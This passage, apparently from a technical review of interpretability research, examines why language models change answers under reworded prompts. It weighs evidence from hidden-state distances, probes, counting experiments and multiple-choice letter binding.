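A regression then measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit comes from the template and how much from the question. The template explained clearly more in nine of the 11 models, all except GPT-2 small and medium. This is surprising, because the question should determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence of unstable answers than it seems. A template can shift logits a great deal without altering any answer, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. And when a template changes the answers to only some questions,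 the effect depends on the combination of template and question, which a regression with one term for each leaves unexplained.

### Whether a high limit explains flips

If the upper limit on the change is low, the two prompts must get nearly the same prediction, but if it is high, the change may be large or negligible. Liu and Chu mostly account for this in their conclusion, saying that a high limit makes it hard to guarantee equal probabilities.

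The paper's appendix shows that the changes can be large in practice. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between variants, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Wording clearly affects this model's predictions, but it is still unclear whether the limit helps explain the size of the effect.

Another appendix gives reason to doubt it. Liu and Chu repeated the analysis for tokens other than the correct answer, including a random digit. The upper limit on the change in log probability was higher for digits than for option letters, but the actual change was much lower. Either the angle between the gradient and the difference in states, which the limit leaves out, matters a good deal here, or the straight-line approximation is failing.

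The linear approximation is doubtful at these distances. Liu and Chu justify it by arguing that prompts with the same meaning lie close together in semantic space, but prompts with the same meaning can still have vectors that are far apart, and Liu and Chu measured distances of up to 70 units. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

The errors can be severe when a model gives one token a probability near 1. For a model with only two possible tokens, x and y, let m be the logit of x minus the logit of y. The log probability of x is −log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is 1 − p, where p is the probability of x. At m = 7, p is 0.999 and the slope is about 0.0009. If a rewording lowers m by 10, the formula limits the change in log probability to 0.009, but the true change is about 3, and y becomes the more likely token. A valid limit would have to use the steepest gradient anywhere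 between the two states, but Liu and Chu use only the gradient at one end.

The formula also treats a single state as determining the output, which is true only at the last layer. Liu and Chu set the distance to zero at one layer in a steering experiment (covered in a later section), and the two predictions still differed.

The limit applies to the probability of a single token, but a flip depends on how the probabilities of different tokens compare. If a template makes the model more likely to begin with a space or a line break, the probabilities of all the option letters fall together and the preferred letter stays the same. The appendix is consistent with this, since the changes for correct and incorrect options were close in size. But it reports only the sizes of the changes, not their directions, so the two could equally have moved in opposite directions, as a flip would require.

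The best behavioural evidence for the limit is its correlation with PromptSensiScore, the existing measure of sensitivity. This score is the share of template pairs in which one template gets a correct answer and the other a wrong one, averaged over questions. If a model answers a question correctly under six of the 12 templates, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the question scores 0.55. Within each model series, models with a higher average limit tended to have a higher score. However, each series contains only two or three models, which also differ in size, width and depth. The correlation compares whole models, so it can't show that the questions with the largest distances are the ones whose answers change.

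### The comparison with an image classifier

The claim that language models disperse similar inputs rests on a contrast with ResNet-101, an image classifier. Liu and Chu trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the average distance between images of the same class. The distance fell over the first three of the network's four stages. At the third stage, versions with lower distances were also more accurate. Liu and Chu infer that good classification depends on clustering, which language models lack.

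The two sets of distances are not comparable. For ResNet, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1. The distance between two such vectors is

|x − y| = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them, so it can never exceed 2. The paper does not mention any such scaling for the language models, and a distance of 70 is impossible with it. The ResNet curve therefore reflects direction alone, and the language-model curve mixes direction with length. Without the scaling, ResNet's distances might have grown too, or with it, the language models' distances might have shrunk.

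The inputs also differ, because images of the same class share a correct answer but show different objects. Their closest counterpart in text would be different questions with the same answer. ResNet's distances rose again in the fourth stage, just before the output, so some separation in late layers is evidently compatible with the clustering that Liu and Chu regard as necessary.

A comparison with unrelated prompts would be more useful. If paraphrases end up 70 units apart and unrelated questions end up 200 apart, the model still groups prompts by meaning. The study has no such baseline, but Shao and colleagues included one in their multilingual experiments, where the middle layers grouped states by question more than by language. A model can show this grouping even as absolute distances grow.

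### Paraphrases against look-alikes

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) use a stricter baseline in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each test item is a triplet of an anchor prompt, a paraphrase and what the paper calls a distractor, a sentence that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. They test whether the anchor lies closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor.

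| Anchor | Look-alike | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | Justin Fleming was native to |
| A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |

The first row comes from CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, and the second from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions with small changes to their objects, attributes or relations. Rizwan and colleagues used 5,000 CounterFact items, with 25 triplets each, and all 4,752 SugarCrepe++ items.

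At every layer, they reduced each text to one vector, by mean pooling or by taking the last-token state, and scaled the vectors to length 1. Unlike the distances in Liu and Chu's study, these therefore cannot grow just because hidden states get longer. With a for the anchor, p for the paraphrase and x for the look-alike, a triplet counts as a success if

d(a, p) < min{d(a, x), d(p, x)}

where d is the distance between two vectors. The success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. If the three distances were random, each would be the smallest equally often, and the rate would be one in three.

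The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a version of Gemma 3 12B called KaLM. The general-purpose models confused paraphrases with look-alikes at every depth. In the middle layers, the success rate often fell and then recovered with mean pooling, while it stayed flat or rose slowly with last-token states. Only late layers separated paraphrases from look-alikes more reliably, and many failures remained even there on SugarCrepe++. Instruction tuning improved the success rate only in the later half of the network.

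The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where noticing the different name is enough. On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the caption's main object changed, but struggled when only an attribute such as colour or a relation such as inside versus outside changed. Shared words still influenced the models even though they had been trained for similarity in meaning.

Most of the models in Wu and colleagues' test with swapped names passed, which seems to conflict with this. But the two candidates in that test contained the same words, so word overlap could not favour either one. In Rizwan and colleagues' test, overlap and meaning favoured different candidates, and overlap often had the stronger effect. A hidden state can represent both wording and meaning, with shared words having more effect on the distance between states.

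Part of the effect probably comes from how the researchers built the vectors. Mean pooling averages over tokens, so two texts that share most of their tokens start out with similar averages. The last-token state depends heavily on the final word, and in the CounterFact example above, the anchor and the look-alike both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to". This could explain why last-token states did clearly worse than mean pooling on CounterFact but often about as well on SugarCrepe++, where most of the sample captions end in a full stop.

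The triplet test supports the claim that wording persists but counts against the claim that differences grow with depth. If paraphrases kept moving apart relative to other prompts in deeper layers, the success rate should fall towards the output. In these models, it tends to rise instead.

### A weak region in the middle layers

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that middle layers represent meaning best. Using Wikipedia text, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at a position from the hidden state at that position. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. They also tested each layer's states as embeddings. In classification, retrieval and similarity rating, quality improved at first, dropped at around 40 to 60% of the network's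 depth, and recovered towards the final layers. Clustering and reranking did not show this dip.

The probe is worst at identifying tokens in the middle layers, yet look-alikes cause the most confusion there. If the model had discarded the wording in those layers, shared words should matter less. SipIt can recover the exact prompt at any depth, so a failed probe does not show that information is missing, a point Nikolaou and colleagues make about probes in general. One possible explanation is that the middle layers hold the tokens in a form that a linear probe cannot easily match to the input embeddings. Two texts with the same tokens would then still have similar states, whether or not a probe can identify those tokens.

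Skean and colleagues found that the best layer for embeddings was often near the middle, where entropy is low and the prompt most compressed. In Rizwan and colleagues' models, by contrast, the compressed layers were among the weakest, and the best layers came after entropy had begun to rise again, usually among the last few. KaLM had a similar weak region although its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so compression is unlikely to be the only cause of the weakness. Both groups agree that the last layer is often not the best choice. They may disagree about the middle layers partly because Skean and colleagues studied several other model families.

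The triplets are a reason for caution about the similarity curves that support absorption in the middle layers. A high cosine similarity between two paraphrases in those layers is weaker evidence of absorption if a sentence with the opposite meaning scores just as high.

None of the triplets measures flips. A model may place "inside of a building" close to "outside of a building" and still answer questions about both correctly, since later layers can use a small part of the vector that barely affects the overall distance. Rizwan and colleagues ran one experiment on outputs, using AlphaEdit, a method that changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual prompt. They then tested prompts about other facts, which the edit should not have affected. The most probable next token changed on 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited one and on 49.3% of those worded differently.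 Shared wording therefore affects what a model outputs after an edit, but the difference is only about seven percentage points.

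## The view that the answer is present but is read out wrongly

On this view, when a language model answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, it has computed the right answer both times, but its late layers fail to express it for one of the wordings. The hidden states for the two wordings can differ in many ways, as long as both contain the right answer. To support the view, a researcher has to find the right answer in the hidden states when the model outputs a wrong one, and then find what keeps the right answer from reaching the output.

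### The repeated-token counting study

The apple-counting study by Venkatesh attempts both. It gave five instruction-tuned models ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10, and Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8.

In the three models that failed, a probe could still read the count at the layer where the wrong answer takes over. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the count that it explains, was 0.997 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.977 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

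To find the component responsible, Venkatesh applied the logit lens in each layer before attention, after attention, and after the MLP. If the highest-scoring number changes between two of these points, the component between them changed it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final switch from 10 to 14 happens in the MLP of layer 26. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP of layer 14 changes 12 to 8. In all three failing models, the wrong answer settles at 85 to 93% of the network's depth.

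Venkatesh's description of this as an MLP overwriting a correct count doesn't fit the logit-lens readings well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number before the MLP is 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 apples, so the MLP usually replaces one wrong number with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number is 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so its match with the ten-apple list is partly coincidence. The probe's count varies with the list, but the leading number often stays the same. The late layers may never have turned the probe's count into a candidate answer.

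Removing the MLP's contribution is a more direct test. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the output of layer 14's MLP to zero never produced the right answer, and for a list of eight apples it turned a correct 8 into a 7. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model still answered 14 for ten apples after layer 26's MLP was zeroed. Replacing that MLP's output with its average over lists of different words worked better. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Because the same average was used for every list, the differences between these answers must have come from the rest of the network. This is good evidence that usable information about the list reaches the late layers of this model and that layer 26 obscures it, although neither intervention restored the correct answer for ten apples.

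The effect depends on the format and on the repeated word. With spaces between the apples, layer 26's MLP raises the score of 14 relative to 10 by 1.75. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, the MLP lowers that relative score by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model answers correctly. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B. That model answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat" or "the", but 10 for the digit 1 or 0, and 9 for the digit 7.

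### Five wordings of the counting prompt

Venkatesh also reworded the instruction in four ways and traced the leading number through layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B. The list contained ten apples each time.

| Wording | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears in this list: … | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear in the following list: …? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
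| List: … How many times does "apple" appear? | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" in this sequence: … | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Count "apple" in: … | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For both the original wording and the "How many times does the word" version, 10 is the leading answer going into layer 26, but the model answers 14 to the original and 10 to the other. The original therefore shows the late flip that the view predicts. But two prompts with the same leading answer can still have different hidden states. Layer 26's MLP pushes towards 14 in both runs, by 1.75 in the original and 1.06 in the other. If 10 led by 1.5 before this push, it would still lead after the smaller push but not after the larger one. Venkatesh concludes that the cause of the flip comes before layer 26, in some difference between the hidden states that can't be seen from the leading answer alone.

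Under the other three wordings, 8 already leads before layer 26, so these runs diverged from the original earlier. Word order may be one reason. When the list comes first, the states at the apple tokens can't depend on the question, because tokens attend only to earlier tokens. That can't explain the short "Count" version, which puts the request first. In the "Tally" run, 8 still leads after layer 26 but the model answers 10, so the last layers correct the answer.

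The same model therefore flips at different depths on the same task. Venkatesh says that the tendency to answer 14 survives most rewordings, but in this table only the original wording produces it. The paraphrases were read only with the logit lens, so a probe might still find the right count in the runs where 8 ranks highest.

### When probes do better than prompts

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes with that of the models' own answers, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate by between 0.7 percentage points, for GPT-J on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20.6 points, for GPT-J on CREAK, a set of true and false statements. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing.

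Much of the probe's lead came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Clear read-out failures, where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, were common only on CREAK. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the model lacked. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, the model beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used one prompt template per experiment and think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK, so part of the largest gap may come from poor wording.

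Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. The table shows Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA and on mathematics word problems.

| Questions | Single answer | Most frequent of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, mostly answered wrongly | 11% | 0% | 53% |
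| TriviaQA, mostly answered correctly | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mathematics, all | 55% | 57% | 70% |

In one case, the model was asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, and the probe picked Blaenavon. But on questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the probe often rejected a right answer that a simple vote would have kept. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe's choice was slightly less accurate than a single answer.

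Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined this hidden knowledge more precisely. Suppose S(q, a) is a score for answer a to question q. They measure knowledge of the question as

K = the share of pairs (correct a, incorrect b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b)

Gekhman and colleagues then compare K computed from a probe's scores with K computed from the model's output probabilities. Across about 1,700 factual questions, the probe's K was higher by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The formal definition averages K over all paraphrases of a question, but they tested only one wording of each to save computation.

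In all three studies, the probe reads a state that follows a candidate answer, whereas the model has to produce the answer from the question alone. Recognising an answer may be easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues partly controlled for this by also asking the model whether a given answer was true, and the probe still did better. But the probe's success at judging a finished answer doesn't show that the answer was already present at the end of the prompt, where a read-out failure would begin.

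*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap. One of its tasks is to rank phrases by how closely they match the rhetorical pattern of a phrase from one of Augustine's Latin sermons. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every other phrase. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.93, but the model scored 0.18 when prompted. On another task, finding stories that illustrate the same proverb, the probe and the prompted model both scored about 0.35.

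A control weakens the rhetorical result. Ranking candidates by distance alone, with no language model, scored 0.98 because matching phrases tend to be close together in a sermon. The probe read states computed from the whole sermon, which can reflect position, while the prompts shuffled the candidates to hide their positions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 when prompted, so the task is possible without position information. It is unclear whether the small model's states contain the rhetorical pattern or mostly the position.

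### Whether the probe computes the answer itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it might compute the answer from information that the model never combines in that way. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a hidden state almost always determines the exact prompt, so a powerful enough probe could recover the question and compute the answer itself. Researchers usually keep probes linear to prevent this, but a linear probe can still rely on features that merely correlate with the answer.

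The counting probe shows how hard a shortcut is to rule out. Before the first layer, its R² is −0.17, which seems to show that the network does the counting. But the last token is the same in all 13 prompts, so at that point the probe has nothing to work with. Venkatesh held out one prompt at a time, and guessing the average of the other 12 counts gives exactly this score:

1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17

The later rise shows that information about the list reaches the last position, but that information could be the list's length rather than the count. A list of nine apples and one banana would distinguish the two. All five models miscounted such a list when spaces separated the words, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the number of words. Venkatesh reports no probe results for these lists.

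Researchers have three main replies to the objection. One is the control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019). The researcher gives the same kind of probe a similar task whose answer the model's states should not contain. If the probe succeeds there too, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, adapts this to 300 questions with a right and a wrong one-token ending, such as 911 and 999 for an ambulance in the United States. The probe must identify which ending the model received. For 52 neutral questions, the difference doesn't depend on factual knowledge, so a probe that detects such knowledge should do worse on them. But the paper reports the probe's accuracy only for all questions together, at most 85% in LLaMA-2 13B, so readers can't tell whether it did worse on the neutral ones.

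Another reply is to test transfer, since a probe that has found a model's general representation of correctness should also work on tasks it was not trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a measure based only on the model's output scores, except between tasks that need similar skills. Marín found somewhat better transfer between transport, medical and financial questions. In three models of 1.6 to 13 billion parameters, the probe scored a right ending above a wrong one 80 to 87% of the time in a new domain. A later section covers transfer to a new wording, which is the important test for paraphrase flips.

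Neither reply shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Showing this requires an intervention, and the averaging experiment at layer 26 comes closest, because the model's own answers began to follow the size of the list. A stricter test would shift the hidden state along the direction the probe reads, for example from ten towards twelve, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Picking among sampled answers, as Orgad and colleagues did, does not change the model's computation.

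### The right label in the wrong format

A model can also settle on the right content but fail to put it in the requested form. Examples include attaching the letter to a multiple-choice option, which the next section covers, and producing structured output. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each reply had to be in JSON, a structured text format, with the category, a short supporting quotation and a list of three key phrases. They compared a base prompt with three paraphrases.

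Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under each paraphrase as under the base prompt for 94 to 95% of items, but the share of replies that met every requirement fell from 50% to 0.7% under one paraphrase and 8% under another. The rewording may have changed the task, because these two paraphrases ask only for three phrases, while the base prompt and the paraphrase that Qwen handled well say that the key phrases must form a list. In the paper's example of an invalid reply, the category is right but the list brackets are missing.

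Llama-3-8B provides better evidence. Under the paraphrase that keeps the list requirement, its valid replies fell from 51% to 15%, while the category matched on 92% of items. Repeating the base prompt three times gave a stable category on 88% of items, so rewording hardly affected that choice. Olmo-3-7B's categories matched on only 20 to 35% of items, but they were almost as unstable when the prompt didn't change.

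Maiti and Chowdhury did not examine hidden states, but their results are consistent with a model that selects a category and then fails to express it properly. However, the format is also part of the request, and the model may have represented that part differently from the start.

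## How models choose an option and attach the answer letter

A model can also go wrong after it has chosen an answer. In a multiple-choice question, it has to find the right option and then produce its letter. If it chooses the right option but gives another option's letter, the answer counts as wrong even though the model understood the question. This kind of read-out failure is convenient to study because an experimenter can change the letters without changing the question or the options.

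Symbol binding means linking an option's text to the letter or number that stands for it. Robinson and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 and tested for binding by giving models the same question with its options in different orders. A model that binds well picks the same text every time, whatever its letter. One way binding can fail is selection bias, documented by Zheng and colleagues (2024), in which a model prefers certain letters, such as A, regardless of what they stand for.

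*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Cloe, a model whose weights can take only three values, answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 MMLU questions. It scored 22.97%, slightly below chance, but the score is almost useless as a measure of its knowledge. Even its full-precision teacher model answered D to 59% of the questions.

### Heads that look up the letter

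In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the components that produce the answer letter in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Most of these components are attention heads. Each attention layer has many heads working in parallel. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and copies information (the value) mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

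On six MMLU topics that Chinchilla handles well, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into the run on another, Chinchilla mostly switched to the letter that was correct for the first question.

The most informative of these components are the correct-letter heads. At the last position of the prompt, they attend to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. They need help to find it. The letter comes before the option's text, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the state at the letter B cannot contain whether option B is right. Another group of heads, the content gatherers, attends from the last position to the text of the right option. The proposed sequence is:

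1. A content gatherer brings information about the right option to the last position.
2. A correct-letter head turns this into a query that amounts to "the third item in the list".
3. The key at each letter marks its place in the list, so the query matches the third letter best.
4. The head copies that letter's identity and raises its score.

Lieberum and colleagues tested parts of this sequence and present the rest as a hypothesis. Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough for the correct-letter heads to work on ordinary questions. These dimensions still worked when the researchers changed the punctuation between options or removed the opening sentence. Heads limited to these dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect when random letters replaced A to D. Chinchilla did badly with the digits 1 to 4 even without any intervention. The heads therefore seem to respond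 partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the familiar letters, which would explain why a format change that only replaces the labels can lower accuracy.

Most of the 13 MLPs strongly promote only one or two letters, and some heads attend mainly to one fixed letter whichever option is correct. These components could plausibly cause selection bias, though Lieberum and colleagues did not test this. Li and Gao (2024) greatly reduced the bias in GPT-2, which tends to answer A, by changing a single vector in an MLP.

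### Position first, then letter

If a model finds the letter by looking up a place in the list, then the place and the letter should be separate pieces of information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, tests this by copying part of a hidden state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose the first prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X, and the third is right, while the second prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the second is right. After the copy, the model should answer C, the third letter in the prompt it is processing, if the copied part holds the position, or R if it holds the letter.

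Mueller and colleagues report that a method trained to find the relevant directions in the hidden state separated position from letter in many layers. The position may occupy a small part of the state. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) intervened on the same variable with a method that divides the space of hidden states into regions. The method's score dropped from 80% to 39% when it could use only the region a state fell in and not the variation within that region. Two states can therefore be close together and still represent different options.

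Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) traced the order in which models choose an option and attach its letter by patching last-token states between versions of one question. They tested Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, they first moved the right option to a different position and kept the labels A to D. Copying the state after layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. They then kept the options in place and changed the labels to 1 to 4, and the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may supply the position of the right option and layer 29 the label found there.

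The late step is clearer with unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed that Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C or D. Olmo switched abruptly to the correct letter at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were 1 to 4, Olmo did not first give probability to A, B, C or D. After choosing an option, a model may start from the letter that option would usually have and switch to the actual label only near the output. If the switch were too late or too weak, the model would give the wrong letter for the right option. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched and traced only correct answers, so their results do not show whether errors arise this way.

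### Probing the end of each option

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined positions in the prompt before the last token. They propose that the model picks an option soon after reading the list and attaches its letter only when it is about to answer.

The experiments tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on two tasks. The colour task, adapted from one by Wiegreffe and colleagues, has 100 items and requires no world knowledge because the prompt states the answer: "This object is white. What color is this object?" Four colours follow as options. The second task has 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy, each with four options. All prompts end with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

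Wong and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether an option was correct from the model's state at the newline that ends the option, where models often collect information about the preceding text. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate to the end. They then applied the probe trained on ARC-Easy to the colour task without retraining. It ranked the right colour first every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen. The models thus appear to evaluate each option as they process it and to represent the result similarly in both tasks.

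The paper says in some places that this probe predicts the correct option and in others that it predicts the option the model will choose. The two differ only when the model answers wrongly, and those are the cases that would reveal a binding failure.

Another probe predicted the overall winner (A, B, C or D) from a single state after the whole list. It succeeded in the middle layers at the newline after the last option. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it did poorly until the late layers, then improved sharply. To find out what information the probe used, Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the letters without moving the options. They then scored the same probe, without retraining it, against the position of the right option and against its new letter.

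| Where the probe reads | Scored on the option's position | Scored on its new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Newline after the last option | Accurate in middle layers | Fails at every layer |
| "Answer: (" | Fails close to the answer | Close to perfect in late layers |

### One question with shuffled letters

Take the question about the white object and shuffle the labels:

(C) white
(A) grey
(D) black
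(B) brown

The correct option, white, comes first in the list but has the letter C. In the probe's training prompts, the first option always had the letter A. At the newline after "brown", the probe would typically output A in the middle layers, which is correct if A means "the first option" and incorrect if it means the letter. At this point the model has identified white as the correct option. At the opening parenthesis after "Answer:", the probe would output C in the late layers, where the model has matched white to its letter in this prompt.

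If the model answers A, it may have chosen grey and attached grey's letter correctly, or it may have chosen white and given it the letter that a first option normally has. An evaluator would record the same wrong answer either way, but binding failed only in the second case. A position probe at the end of the list could distinguish the two cases.

The permutation test is good evidence that the probe reads position at an earlier place and the letter at a later one, but weaker evidence that the letter is missing from the earlier place. In training, position and letter always went together, so the probe could succeed by using either. A probe that relies on position will fail on shuffled letters, even if the same state also contains the letter in some other direction. Training a new probe on prompts with shuffled letters would test whether it does.

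### Patching results that fit the account poorly

Wong and colleagues also patched states at the newlines that end the options. They ran a clean prompt and an altered one, in which they had swapped either the letters or the texts of two options. They then copied states from the clean run into the altered run and measured

faithfulness = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

where each term is the logit of the clean prompt's answer in that run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean answer, and 0 means that it has no effect.

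They copied either the whole state or only its component along the correctness probe's direction. They chose which newline received each state by matching options with either the same text or the same letter.

| Swapped in the altered prompt | Options matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
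| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

When they copied only the probe direction, the patch worked if they matched options by letter but had little or no useful effect if they matched them by text. Wong and colleagues conclude that this component is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that it marks an option as correct, since any such signal would produce the same results. Suppose the correct answer, white, is A in the clean prompt and B in the altered one. Matching by text copies the mark from white to white, so the patch changes almost nothing. Matching by letter moves the mark to grey, which is now labelled A, and the model answers A. The result does show that the model's later computation uses the signal, which supports the claim that the model evaluates the options early.

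The whole-state results are harder to reconcile with the two-stage account. When the letters change places and the researchers match options by text, each newline receives a state from an option with the same text and position but a different letter. If the model attached letters at the very end by looking them up in the prompt, the patch should have no effect, because the altered prompt still labels white as B. Yet faithfulness was 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. The newline states must therefore carry some form of the letter that later layers rely on, which means the model does at least part of the binding while reading the options.

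Wong and colleagues say that their results don't require an explicit representation of the letter at the newline, but the copied states must have contained something that distinguishes A from B. In Qwen, this may be a mix of the option's place in the list and its letter's place in the alphabet, because in their plots the states at the labels changed their arrangement considerably when the letters were out of order. Llama's states depended more on the order of the list.

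The two models also respond differently when the texts change places and the options are matched by letter. Copying the whole state scores 0.91 in Qwen but 0.18 in Llama, where copying the single probe direction scores 0.75. Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama the whole state clashes with the unchanged text around it.

In a last patching experiment, Wong and colleagues copied the part of the state that the four-way winner probe reads, which supposedly holds the decision. Patching it at the newline after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, and faithfulness rose sharply only near the end, at the opening parenthesis. The two-stage account predicts this for prompts with swapped letters, because the winner's position is the same in both prompts. But swapping the texts changes the winning position, so the patch at the newline should have changed the answer if the model later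 read its decision from there.

Wong and colleagues accept that the early signal doesn't control the letter by itself. The model may not use it at all. In Chinchilla, the content gatherers attend from the last position to the text of the correct option. A similar route in Llama and Qwen would bypass any information about the winning option at the last newline. There is good evidence that the model evaluates each option early and that a late state fixes the letter. It is much less certain that the model makes a single choice between these two stages, before any letter is involved.

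### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Log-likelihood scoring often uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to the option letters as the next token. In *"My Answer is C"*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2024) found that in instruction-tuned models, the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the one the model names in its written answer.

Such a mismatch can have causes other than a binding failure. A model trained for conversation may be about to open with a phrase such as "The correct answer", in which case the first-token letter probabilities describe a reply it was unlikely to give. Tokenization adds to the problem. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening parenthesis because Chinchilla otherwise spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter. With numbered options, they had to add up the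 probabilities of the digit, the digit with a colon and the number as a word. A rewording that shifts probability between such forms can change which option scores highest on the first token without changing the written answer.

### Labels that pull the answer

Labels can also affect the answers of much larger models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 23 settings and about 1.35 million calls. In one set of prompts, Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and told it to answer A for yes or B for no. Huang then independently changed "approve" to "oppose", swapped the meanings of the labels, and reversed their printed order. These changes separate three possible biases, towards the letter A, towards the option printed first, and towards the affirmative verdict.

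Every setting showed at least one such pull by the paper's unadjusted intervals, but the kind varied between models. A label's pull tended to be stronger the more it resembled a real yes or no. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull of actual answer words was 0.37 higher than that of arbitrary labels, on a scale with a maximum of 1. With reasoning, the difference was −0.01. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the pull of answer words persisted with reasoning.

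Huang also fitted a simple formula for how such a pull combines with the model's view of a dilemma:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of choosing one of the two courses of action. θ is the model's view, which runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate numerical ratings. m is the strength of the pull, with a plus sign when the pull is toward that course and a minus sign when it is away from it, and s determines how sharply the answer switches as θ changes. Huang applied the formula to the pull of the words "yes" and "no" and to the pull of printed position.

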